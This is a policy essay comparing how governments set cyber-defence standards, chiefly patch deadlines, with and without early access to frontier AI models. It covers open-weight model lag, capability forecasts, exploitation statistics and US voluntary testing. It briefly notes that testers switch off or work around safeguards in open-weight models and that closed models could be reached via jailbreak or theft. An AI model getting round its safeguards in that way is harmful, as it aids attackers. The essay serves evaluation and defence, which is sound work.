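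On 18 June the agency published a second document, *Frontier AI*, with stronger advice. Organisations "should assume that they will be compromised", because zero-days are hard to prevent or detect and there is less time to patch newly published flaws. The agency recommended monitoring networks for unusual behaviour, preparing a plan for incidents, and moving administrators' login pages and old systems off the public internet. It also advised organisations that want to search their own code with AI to run the model in an isolated test environment with as few permissions as possible, and to have a way to weed out false alarms before the search starts.

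The agency had toughened its position in eight weeks with no known access to Mythos Preview, based mostly on what it called "significant industry reporting". Like Whitehouse's agency, which had different access, it decided that faster patching would not be enough and that organisations should expose fewer systems.

### Judging the documents by the four tests

An effective standard has to address the real threat, have roughly the right numbers, be possible to follow, and keep up with change. None of the documents does well on all four.

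CISA's directive addresses only part of the threat. It ranks each flaw separately, and Kevin Greene of the security company BeyondTrust objected in SecurityWeek that it ignores where an attacker could go next. A minor flaw on a machine that leads to administrators' accounts may be more dangerous than a severe flaw on an isolated machine. AISI's tests on simulated networks measured this ability to move between machines, so the results might have persuaded CISA to account for it. The directive also offers little help when no patch exists. New Zealand's June guidance and Whitehouse's advice are more useful in that case because they recommend reducing exposure and watching for intruders, which can help against flaws that nobody has reported.

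Of these agencies, only CISA gives numbers that could prove right or wrong. New Zealand's agency advised "patch frequently", which is correct whether attackers need a day or a month to exploit a flaw, but doesn't help a manager decide whether to pay for weekend staff. CISA's deadlines are in calendar days, so a flaw added to its catalog on a Friday can be due on Monday.

CISA's accompanying guidance goes further than its deadlines, though it isn't binding. According to Inside Privacy's summary, it recommends that agencies identify the most urgent cases within two hours of a flaw entering the catalog, save evidence of any break-in and install the critical patches within 24 hours, and finish a report on what they found within 72 hours. This suggests that CISA wanted the patches installed sooner but thought three days was the shortest deadline it could impose.

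Feasibility is the directive's weakest point so far, although the evidence is indirect. Verizon found that the share of known exploited flaws that organisations fully fixed fell from 38% to 26% in 2025. These figures cover organisations in general, not only federal agencies. They also predate the directive, so they can't show whether it works, only how far typical practice was from a three-day deadline.

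CISA's own evidence is more encouraging but comes from one agency, where 1% of flaws needed fixing in three days. Whether that is manageable depends on how many open flaws an agency has. At that rate, an agency with 1,000 would have ten to fix in three days, and one with 50,000 would have 500. This may be why Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalog, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent even though they apply to a small share of flaws.

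Agencies also need the ratings that determine each deadline. CISA says in the directive that it publishes them for every catalogued flaw, but Garrity found ratings for only 45.8% of publicly known flaws. VulnCheck sells ratings that fill the gap, so it has an interest in pointing this out. If the figure is right, agencies must judge for themselves whether attackers could automate attacks on each of the remaining flaws, which are more than half of those publicly known. Few agencies have staff who could do this well, and hardly any had a frontier model to try it with.

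CISA may struggle to catch up on the ratings. Andersen told lawmakers in April that the agency's resources were "more limited than I would like", Axios reported. Butera said CISA could help agencies check for intruders, which would add to its work. CISA also committed to monitoring compliance, according to HSToday.

The British letter is much easier to follow because its recommendations are less demanding. A small company can get a Cyber Essentials certificate without a team of security specialists. This is an advantage in a document addressed to every business in the country, but a government could easily lose it by trying to turn its test results into detailed rules.

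CISA has the best arrangements for revision. It can change a flaw's ratings at any time without amending the directive, and it will review the deadlines every fiscal year. According to Automox, CISA has committed to tightening them if attackers' AI improves. An annual review is slow if capabilities double every four months. New Zealand's agency added to its advice after eight weeks, but non-binding advice is far easier to revise.

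CISA's access could matter most in the review. Deciding whether attackers' AI has improved enough to justify a shorter deadline requires measuring that improvement, and CISA now has a model it could use to do so.

### What else could explain the differences

Legal power explains the contrast between Britain and the United States better than access does. CISA can order federal civilian agencies to meet a deadline, but Kendall and Jarvis were writing to private businesses they could not command, so a three-day deadline in their open letter would have had no force. If the two governments had exchanged test results in April, the ministers would probably still have written a letter and CISA would still have issued a directive.

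The agencies without access could still read test results. AISI published its evaluation of Mythos Preview, which Ofcom used within days, and Anthropic published its own tests. The comparison is therefore between agencies that could run the model and agencies that could only read about it. It might have come out quite differently if nobody outside Anthropic had tested the model. New Zealand's agency could write sensible guidance partly because other organisations had tested the model and published what they found.

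Agencies also borrow from each other and from the same older sources. Garrity noted that CISA's directive resembled recent guidance from India and the UK. FedRAMP brought forward its compliance date because of the directive. Cloud companies had until June 2027 to adopt FedRAMP's rules, with a grace period until January 2028. They now have until 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. Documents may be similar only because one agency read another's work, so six similar documents do not amount to six independent judgements.

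AISI had access in April because Britain had spent years building an institute that developers wanted to work with, and a country that can do that probably has good advisers in its other agencies too. If the British documents had been clearly better, those advisers, rather than early access, could have been the reason. CISA and New Zealand's agency also had more to draw on, since by June they could read two months of evidence that the British ministers did not have in April.

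A fairer comparison would follow one agency before and after it got access. CISA's first review of its deadlines will come close to this, and NIST's Cyber AI Profile may allow another such comparison. NIST published a preliminary draft of the profile in December 2025, four months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. CAISI is part of NIST, so the profile's writers have colleagues who test frontier models. Changes in later versions could show what those tests added, if NIST explains them.

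The most serious gap is that nobody can yet know how many agencies will meet CISA's deadlines or whether those that do will suffer fewer break-ins. CISA will report on progress every year to the White House budget office, the national cyber director and the homeland security secretary. The British and New Zealand documents are even harder to evaluate, because a business that improves its security rarely records whose advice it followed.

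CISA's directive is still useful evidence that an agency can write a specific rule without running a model. It shows that a government can set detailed deadlines using records of past attacks, scans of its own networks and conversations with the people who install updates. It does not show that the deadlines are right. The deadlines for flaws that nobody has exploited yet are the most likely to be wrong, because records of past attacks are least informative about those flaws.

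## Can other evidence replace early access?

Governments without early access can still read what developers publish, test downloadable (open-weight) models, extrapolate from older models and count attacks. Developers usually publish a report on the day they announce a model. An open-weight model of similar ability follows about half a year later, and the record of attacks can take years to fill in.

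### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the closest substitute, because an agency can run them on its own machines without asking anyone. It can also switch off their safeguards, train them further and study their internal workings, which few outsiders can do with a closed model. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, safeguards hardly hindered the testers. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and the testers asked again. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

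The tests are also cheap. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at one of its cyber ranges cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Anthropic's Opus models. However, the largest open models need expensive servers or a hosting company that the agency trusts with its test data.

The main drawback is the lag behind the best closed models. Estimates of it vary with the test.

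| Open-weight model | Compared with | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from January to September 2025 | Closed frontier | AISI's internal tests | 6–10 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI's short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI's cyber ranges | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Closed frontier | Epoch AI's combined cyber index | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | Three newer AISI ranges | About 5 months |

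The broadest recent estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in cyber capability is six to seven months, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, published on 16 October. A week later, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI later found about as good as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three cyber ranges. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights by 4 November, a lag of about five months (last row of the table). Five to seven months is therefore a reasonable estimate for late 2026. An agency should not use a figure for AI in general, because Epoch AI puts the overall lag since January at only four months.

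Kimi K3.1 Pro is also a test of whether developers can limit hacking ability in a model they give away. Moonshot filtered material about cyberattacks out of the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model still solved 81% of tasks on the company's own test of exploiting real flaws, compared with 33.3% for its predecessor, Kimi K3. A version trained without the filtering solved 90.5%, so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Most of the skill seems to have come with general improvements in the model, so a standard requiring developers to filter their training data would probably slow the spread of hacking ability only a little. Moonshot also reported a score of 85.7% for a rival open model from DeepSeek, which anyone who wanted more hacking ability could have downloaded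 instead.

ENISA had access to Mythos 5 by 10 September, after months of negotiation. Eight weeks later, even an agency that had never spoken to Anthropic could run a roughly comparable model.

Criminals can download an open-weight model on the same day governments can. Tests of these models are good evidence of what attackers can do now, but they give governments no time to prepare. They can also make the frontier look less dangerous than it is. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release, but that it was still significantly less capable than the best closed American models.

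The Brussels policy institute CEPS suggested in June that if developers show dangerous abilities to defenders first, the six months before an open model catches up are "a window for defenders to prepare". CEPS admits that the weak point is who counts as a defender, since early access went first to companies such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia. CEPS's pessimistic scenario had an open equivalent of Mythos appearing within 18 months, but one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, appeared in less than five.

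The lag between closed and open models is also short for a government. CISA gave federal agencies 180 days to meet its new patching deadlines, about as long as the lag itself. An agency that waits for an open model to start writing a rule won't have it in force until at least half a year after attackers have the model. It would do better to write the rule from the published results for the closed model, assume that attackers will have something similar in about six months, and use the open model to check the details.

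That assumption can fail. AISI warned that the lag it had measured did not predict how soon open models would match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Open models did match it after roughly that lag, but this is one case.

### Forecasting from older models

An agency that wants advance warning of more capable frontier models can extrapolate from past trends. If the length of task a model can do doubles every *d* months, a starting length of *H* becomes *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* months.

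AISI measured a time horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in late September 2025, a little over six months before Mythos Preview. Extrapolating from that measurement to April 2026 gives just under half an hour with the eight-month doubling time AISI estimated in November 2025, and about 40 minutes with its February estimate of 4.7 months. But Mythos Preview solved all of AISI's tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more.

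The forecast was too low partly because it started from Sonnet 4.5, which was not the best model at hacking even when it was new. But a starting point four times higher would still have given a forecast of less than three hours.

Epoch AI's index is a fairer measure because it combines many benchmarks. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend. If ability doubles every 4.7 months, a forecaster who is seven months late underestimates a model by a factor of about 2.8. If an agency reviews a patch deadline once a year, that delay could leave the deadline out of date for more than half the time between reviews.

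The same trend implied that closed models would reach Mythos Preview's level around November 2026. By coincidence, an open-weight model of roughly that level became available then. An agency concerned only with what criminals could download would therefore have had about the right date, though for the wrong reason. It would still have missed anyone who gained access to a closed model earlier through a jailbreak or theft.

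It is also hard to know when a trend has changed. After Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, AISI could not tell whether the two models were a one-off or the start of faster growth. A forecaster could reasonably have assumed either, but the resulting forecasts would soon differ widely. A doubling time of four months gives eightfold growth over a year, compared with less than threefold for a doubling time of eight months. The practical answer is to forecast a range and write the rule so that a measured event, such as an open model passing a given test, triggers an early review.

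Simpler forecasts were also wrong in 2026. In late September, experts expected about 96,000 newly recorded software flaws by the end of the year (Greig, 2026, *Google*). The total passed 100,000 in mid-November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*).

### What the records of attacks show

The public count of flaws more than doubled in a year. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites one counter's totals of 48,150 for all of 2025 and 97,664 for 2026 up to the morning of 14 November. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI.

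Attackers used only a small share of these flaws. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* compared the number of flaws with new evidence of exploitation to the number published in the same period. The ratio peaked at 2.7% in late 2023 and was 1.4% in the first half of 2026, down from 1.9% a year earlier according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*. It was still about 1.4% by November.

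Other organisations count differently but also found that exploitation grew more slowly than publication.

| Source of the count | Period | Published flaws | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | First half of 2026, against the previous six months | Up 45% | Up 10% |
| Cisco Talos, using CISA's catalog | Year to October 2026 | Up 105% | Up 37% |
| Google | January to August 2026 | Monthly total doubled | 141, against 127 in all of 2025 |

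Microsoft is an extreme case. It published about 100 flaws a month before June and 1,415 in October, according to *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026). When the October updates came out, attackers were known to have used one of those 1,415 flaws. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) covers the figures.

A model was reported in April to have found thousands of serious flaws, but attacks rose nowhere near in proportion. A newly found flaw does harm only when someone with a motive turns it into an attack and reaches a machine that is still vulnerable. Criminals may already have had enough old flaws to work with, defenders may have fixed the new ones first, or most criminals may not yet have had a model good enough to exploit them. The first two explanations would justify some calm, but the third would stop applying once good open-weight models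 spread. Counts of flaws and attacks cannot show which explanation is right.

The number of exploited flaws can rise even while their share of published flaws stays steady. VulnCheck recorded 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, and Cornelißen gives VulnCheck's total by mid-November as 1,363. If the two figures count the same thing, the monthly rate more than doubled after June, and the share stayed level only because publication grew at the same rate. This increase deserves more attention than the 1.4% figure, though a change in how VulnCheck collects reports could also explain it.

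The share is an unreliable statistic in any case. The public scoreboard Zero Day Clock deliberately omits it, because the number of published flaws has grown partly through a rule change that lets more organisations register them. This raises the total without making anyone less safe. Many of the flaws attackers use in a given month are also years old, so the ratio largely compares two different sets of flaws.

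For a patch deadline, the timing of attacks is more useful than the share. Garrity found that the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Even so, a 14-day deadline would come too late for some flaws. Attackers had used 23% of the exploited flaws on or before the day of publication, when no deadline could have helped, and some of the others within days. In February, CISA drew attention to a flaw in BeyondTrust software that an AI agent built by Hacktron AI had found. Greig reports that one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure and five more groups within a week.

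The median may have fallen without attackers getting faster. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication in the first half of 2026, almost the same as in 2024 and 2025. A large increase in new flaws also makes recent ones a bigger share of what attackers can choose from, which by itself lowers the median.

Such records always lag, because somebody has to notice an attack and report it before a catalogue can list it. Garrity notes that exploitation often comes months or years after a flaw is published, so the figures for 2026 will keep rising. Catalogues also miss some exploited flaws. VulnCheck runs deliberately vulnerable machines to attract attackers, and on them it saw attacks on 61 of the year's newly exploited flaws, only 12 of which CISA had listed. If that figure is right, agencies following CISA's directive will often set too long a deadline for fixing a flaw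 because the official catalogue does not yet show it as exploited. VulnCheck offers its fuller list for free.

Records of attacks seldom show whether AI was involved. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers had credited to AI-assisted searches, attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for all flaws. But these figures only track how the flaws were found, and the attackers may have written their exploits by hand. Direct evidence is rare. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes an attacker who had planned to make wide use of a zero-day exploit that the company believes AI developed. One case shows that attackers can do this, but not how often they do.

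### Developers' own reports

Developers' reports, by contrast, come out early, cover the newest model, and often contain the figures that standard-writers most need, such as Anthropic's measurements of how quickly Mythos Preview could turn a patch into an exploit. Nobody outside the company could have produced those measurements in June without its help.

The reports also allow some comparison between companies. Irregular's CyScenarioBench benchmark tests whether a model can carry out an attack from beginning to end. Epoch AI collected the scores from the developers' publications and confirmed with Irregular that they were comparable. Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 16.6%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark completed none. An agency without any access could have learned from these scores that the danger in mid-2026 was concentrated in a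 few companies' models.

A government without early access would have had to check how each published result was scored. OpenAI counts one of its own cyber ranges as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, while AISI reports how often a single attempt succeeds. A model with a 10% chance on each independent attempt would pass OpenAI's test 81% of the time, so the two scores are not comparable.

Companies choose what to report, and their incentives conflict. A frightening result attracts attention and can persuade banks and software makers that they need the product. It can also prompt the government to intervene, as it did in June when Anthropic had to take two models offline. After that, every American developer had some reason to understate its next model's hacking skills and overstate its safeguards. Moonshot, which the White House had accused in July of using banned chips, had an obvious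 reason to advertise that it had removed cyberattack material. It deserves some credit for also publishing the 81% figure, which shows how little the removal achieved.

Large totals need the most care. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from its searches for flaws. When Garrity checked in the summer, the company's public ledger had 1,611 entries, the same as at its launch in May, and 126 findings had become published flaws. By 9 November, VulnCheck credited Anthropic with 442 published flaws, about half a percent of the year's total. Garrity's conclusion that people had overhyped the technology goes a little far, because volunteers who maintain software can take months to confirm and fix a flaw, and companies have good reason to keep unfixed ones private. But the gap between findings and published flaws shows that a count of findings is no basis for estimating how many updates administrators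 will have to install.

A developer is more credible on exact, repeatable measurements than on totals, and on weaknesses it admits than on strengths it claims. For instance, Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview did not help sell the new model.

### Three cases from cryptography

Governments have written security standards against attacks they could not yet test. Most public-key encryption, the kind that lets strangers exchange secrets online, depends on the difficulty of mathematical problems such as factoring very large numbers. In 1994 Peter Shor proved that a large enough quantum computer could solve these problems quickly. NIST asked cryptographers for replacements in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024, when no quantum computer could yet break the old encryption.

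NIST could do this because Shor's result was a calculation about a machine nobody had built. The number of steps in the attack grows roughly with the cube of the key's length, so doubling the length makes the attacker's work only about eight times harder. Longer keys therefore wouldn't have given enough protection, and the ciphers had to be replaced. For ciphers in which both sides share one secret key, the best known quantum search reduces 2^*n* guesses to about 2^(*n*/2), so doubling the key's length restores the old level of protection. NIST could use the theory to work out which standards to replace and which to adjust, and by how much, but not when the machine would be built.

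Theory did not ensure that the proposed replacements for encryption vulnerable to quantum computers were safe. SIKE, one of the candidates, survived several years of review before two researchers broke it in 2022, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. NIST avoided standardizing SIKE by running an open contest in which anyone could attack the candidates.

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) shows what privileged knowledge can add. IBM designed the cipher, and the US government adopted it in 1977 after the NSA had reviewed it. Outsiders were suspicious of some unexplained tables that were central to the design. Around 1990, the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a powerful new attack that examines how small changes in a message affect the encrypted result. It easily broke several similar ciphers, but DES resisted it surprisingly well. In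 1994, Don Coppersmith of IBM explained that the designers had known of the attack twenty years earlier, had chosen the tables to withstand it, and had kept quiet at the NSA's request.

This is the best historical argument for early access, since no outsider could have chosen those tables for the right reason. But DES failed because its key was too short, which outsiders had seen from the start. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman calculated in 1977 that a machine costing about $20 million could try every key in a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, built a key-searching machine for less than $250,000 and found a key in 56 hours. The NSA had wanted an even shorter key, according to its own declassified history. The people with secret knowledge chose strong tables but a key that was too short, because they also had an interest in reading other people's messages.

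That conflict of interest did more harm with Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating the random numbers that encryption needs to make keys. NIST included it in a standard in 2006. It used two fixed points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*, which the NSA supplied without explaining how it had chosen them. At each step the generator multiplied a secret number *s* by *Q* to produce its output, and by *P* to produce its next secret. Anyone who knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ* can work out *sQ* from the output by guessing a few missing bits, then multiply it by *d* to get *sP*, which gives them the next secret and every "random" number after it.

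Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in 2007. NIST advised against using the method only in 2013, after newspapers reported on leaked NSA documents that suggested a deliberate back door, and later withdrew it. Nobody has published *d*, so the back door remains unproven, but the standard was indefensible either way. In 2014, outside reviewers told NIST to build its own expertise so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it if necessary.

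An agency without early access to AI models is in a similar position when a better-informed government or company offers it a threshold or a deadline. It should ask for the reasoning and enough evidence to check it. A partner that can share only the threshold or deadline may still be right, as the designers of DES were about their tables, but the agency can't tell whether the advice is sound or untrustworthy, as Dual_EC_DRBG was.

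### Is there a theory of AI hacking?

AI has no equivalent of Shor's proof. Researchers can often predict how well a larger model will guess the next word of a text, but they can't calculate from its size or training how long it will take to exploit a flaw in a web server. The doubling times come only from curves fitted to a few past models.

Defenders have the nearest thing to a theory, because some protections remove the flaw and so hold however clever the attacker is. The FreeBSD mistake, in which the program copied 400 bytes into a space for 96, can't give an attacker control if the programming language checks the size of every copy. With more effort, engineers can prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, as they did in 2009 for seL4, a small operating-system kernel of under 10,000 lines. Such a proof may not protect the program if the specification is wrong or the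 hardware misbehaves, and most of the software in a hospital or a ministry is far too large and old for anyone to prove correct soon.

A government with no access to any model can still require these protections in new software, for the same reason that NIST could replace its ciphers early. It can't set a patch deadline that way, because the deadline is for flaws that remain in old software, and someone has to measure how fast attackers can exploit them.

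## How does voluntary testing work in the United States?

Measuring how quickly a new model can exploit old flaws usually requires the developer's consent in the United States, because no federal law makes companies submit a model for testing before they release it. Since June 2026 the government has had two voluntary arrangements. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has agreements with individual developers. An executive order added a second arrangement led by the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, which need only consult the Commerce Department.

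### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced its first agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after public release. The Trump administration later renamed the institute and renegotiated the agreements to reflect its priorities. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

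NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The total does not show how many concerned hacking. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers can find out what a model can do, even if the public version would refuse.

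Staff from other agencies can take part in the evaluations and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. An agency writing a patching rule could learn from CAISI's tests without having the model. The taskforce does not seem to have helped CISA much in April. CAISI was reportedly testing Mythos Preview then, but CISA reportedly knew about the model only from Anthropic's briefing.

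The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public reporting of test results and did not cover every frontier developer. The May agreements covered more developers but still did not provide for public reporting.

### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

The order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets out several steps for a developer with a powerful new model.

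The developer can first ask the government whether the model is a "covered frontier model". Officials assess its hacking ability with a classified benchmark. The NSA's director then decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the NSA's director sets the threshold, applies it to each model, or does both.

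If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". These partners may get a model long before the public does, although some news reports describe the period as 30 days before public release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners on 7 April and never released it generally. If the order had been in force, the government could have started testing the model around 8 March.

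Thirty days is much longer than the four days AISI had to test GPT-6.2 Astra before release. A tester could fit in 46 consecutive runs of the length that model typically needed on AISI's hardest range, and still have time to improve the instructions between runs. But 30 days is the maximum, and a developer can offer less. An earlier draft of the order specified 90 days. Insurance Journal reported that David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, welcomed the change because companies could comply "without delaying new model releases".

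The order also gave CISA 30 days, until 2 July, to issue binding directives and other guidance for protecting civilian agencies. CISA published its patching directive, BOD 26-04, after eight days. Unlike this one-time deadline for an agency, the access period starts again with each covered model and depends on the developer's cooperation.

The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. The order says this should strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. A separate clause directs CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate", so some governments outside Washington could get access this way.

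Section 3(c) rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or any other requirement for approval before release. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without authority from Congress. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, nevertheless describes the benchmark as the foundation a workable mandatory system would need. A future Congress could make the tests compulsory without designing them from scratch.

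### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to develop the benchmark and write a framework for the voluntary reviews. The White House said it had met the deadline. It briefed companies on the result on 4 August but did not publish the framework. The benchmark and the threshold are classified but the framework is not, according to The Next Web. An official said the White House does not publish a document simply because it is unclassified.

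Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefings or heard about them. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a risk to national security. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them.

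The framework would also limit employees' access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, who would then be unable to fully use their newest model for up to a month. The limit could also refer to government employees, since the order asks for protection against insiders who might steal or misuse a model.

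Officials reportedly told companies to submit models that were nearly ready for launch. Testing near-final models would help with a problem AISI had in April, when it tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received. But it also gives developers less time to fix whatever the testers find.

The framework excludes open-weight models, so it does not cover the Chinese models that most worry US officials. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for those models. A voluntary system depends on companies wanting the US government's goodwill, and the Chinese developer Moonshot has little reason to seek it.

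The exclusion is harder to justify for American open-weight models. The developer cannot withdraw such a model after release, whereas Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in June. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for an open-weight model than for an equally capable closed one.

The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) listed basic facts that outsiders did not know, such as which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project had sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing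 Framework*.

### Who chooses the trusted partners?

The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shows how the system worked before the framework was ready. OpenAI had planned a general launch. It showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities and, at the government's request, began with a limited preview for a small group of partners on 26 June. It also told the government who those partners were. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report from 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release. The general launch followed a day later, 13 days later than it would have without the government's request.

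Later in July, CNBC reported that the White House was now deciding which organisations could use the most capable American models. Two people familiar with the matter said the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak programme would need government approval. According to The Next Web, a White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation is voluntary.

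Both accounts may be partly true. The order lets the government help choose partners, and a developer that has just seen a competitor's models taken offline may treat a government objection as a veto. The government would then control the list of partners without formally approving it.

This affects standards in two ways. An agency outside the US government, such as ENISA, may need that government's agreement, as well as the developer's, to get early access. The list also determines which banks, hospitals and software makers get early experience with a model. Standard-writers need to hear from these organisations to set deadlines that people can meet. If the list contains mainly large companies, evidence about which deadlines are feasible will come mainly from organisations with large security teams.

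### The clearinghouse for software flaws

The order also directed the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which collects reports of software flaws and helps get them fixed. The White House launched it in July as Gold Eagle. The Treasury runs it, with help from CISA, the Pentagon, open-source programmers and companies that operate critical infrastructure.

Someone who uses AI to find a software flaw can report it through a platform that the White House developed with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for AI cyber threats, helps check the finding, ranks it by urgency and coordinates the fix. It also tries to stop several organisations from searching the same code. Officials said they would use closed models, including Mythos, to look for flaws, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for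 AI cyber threats*.

Gold Eagle gives defenders ranked warnings and instructions for fixing flaws. In *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), the White House promised "actionable threat and remediation information" for the federal government and the private sector, but no information about how models perform in tests. A hospital could learn from Gold Eagle that it should update a particular program today, but the warning would not show standard-writers how long a model takes to write an exploit for an average flaw.

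Gold Eagle's records could still help with standards. They should show how many reported flaws turn out to be real, how long developers take to fix them and how often the fixes cause problems. These figures determine whether a three-day deadline is realistic. CISA contributes to the clearinghouse and is well placed to use them when it reviews its deadlines. Other agencies would need the Treasury to publish the figures.

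Gold Eagle is also an attractive target for foreign spies because it gathers details of unfixed flaws in one place. The Congressional Research Service raises this risk and adds that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

### Who sees the test results?

CAISI might have been the natural source of information for everyone else. In June, however, administration officials, including national cyber director Cairncross, told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was expected to keep testing and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

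The pause seems to have been partial. CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released only in July. Kimi K3 is a Chinese open-weight model, so publishing its results revealed no American company's secrets. If CAISI now reports only on such models, its readers learn what attackers can download today but not what they may have in five to seven months.

CAISI's position had weakened further by November. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. In the spring, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, had reportedly lost the director's job after four days. The administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White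 House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

There is no evidence that anyone in the White House has changed a test result. But the White House also has a say in when models are released and who gets them first, so it has an interest in what the tests find. Publishing test results regularly would let outsiders notice if the findings began to shift to suit White House policy.

| Information | Who receives it | Published? |
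|---|---|---|
| CAISI's test results | Evaluators in other agencies, and probably the developer | Hardly at all since June |
| Benchmark and threshold | The agencies involved, and others "as appropriate" | No, they are classified |
| Framework for reviews | Companies that officials have briefed | No, although it is unclassified |
| Gold Eagle's warnings | Federal and private defenders | Patches are public, but no statistics are known |

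Some standard-writers are better placed than others to learn about the testing. CISA helps design the framework and advises on the threshold, so it should know a good deal. NIST, which includes CAISI, has a consulting role. State regulators, private standards bodies and foreign agencies have no such role. Under the order, officials may share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but the order does not mention anyone who writes standards.

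### Does the secrecy make sense?

The administration has given few public reasons for withholding the framework. *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that it did not answer when Semafor asked for an explanation. There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret. A developer who knew the tasks could train a model to fall just below the threshold, and a hostile government could learn which abilities the NSA fears most. Test results may also describe unfixed flaws. Developers are more likely to volunteer a model if they trust the government with their trade secrets, and the order requires protection for intellectual property.

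The case for secrecy is much weaker for the framework, which officials have not classified. They could publish its procedures, definitions and terms of participation for companies without revealing any tests. AISI publishes success rates on its cyber ranges without explaining how to repeat the attacks, and OpenAI has published its definition of "Critical" hacking ability. If the US government described its threshold in similar terms, standard-writers in Canada or Ohio would know roughly what it considers dangerous.

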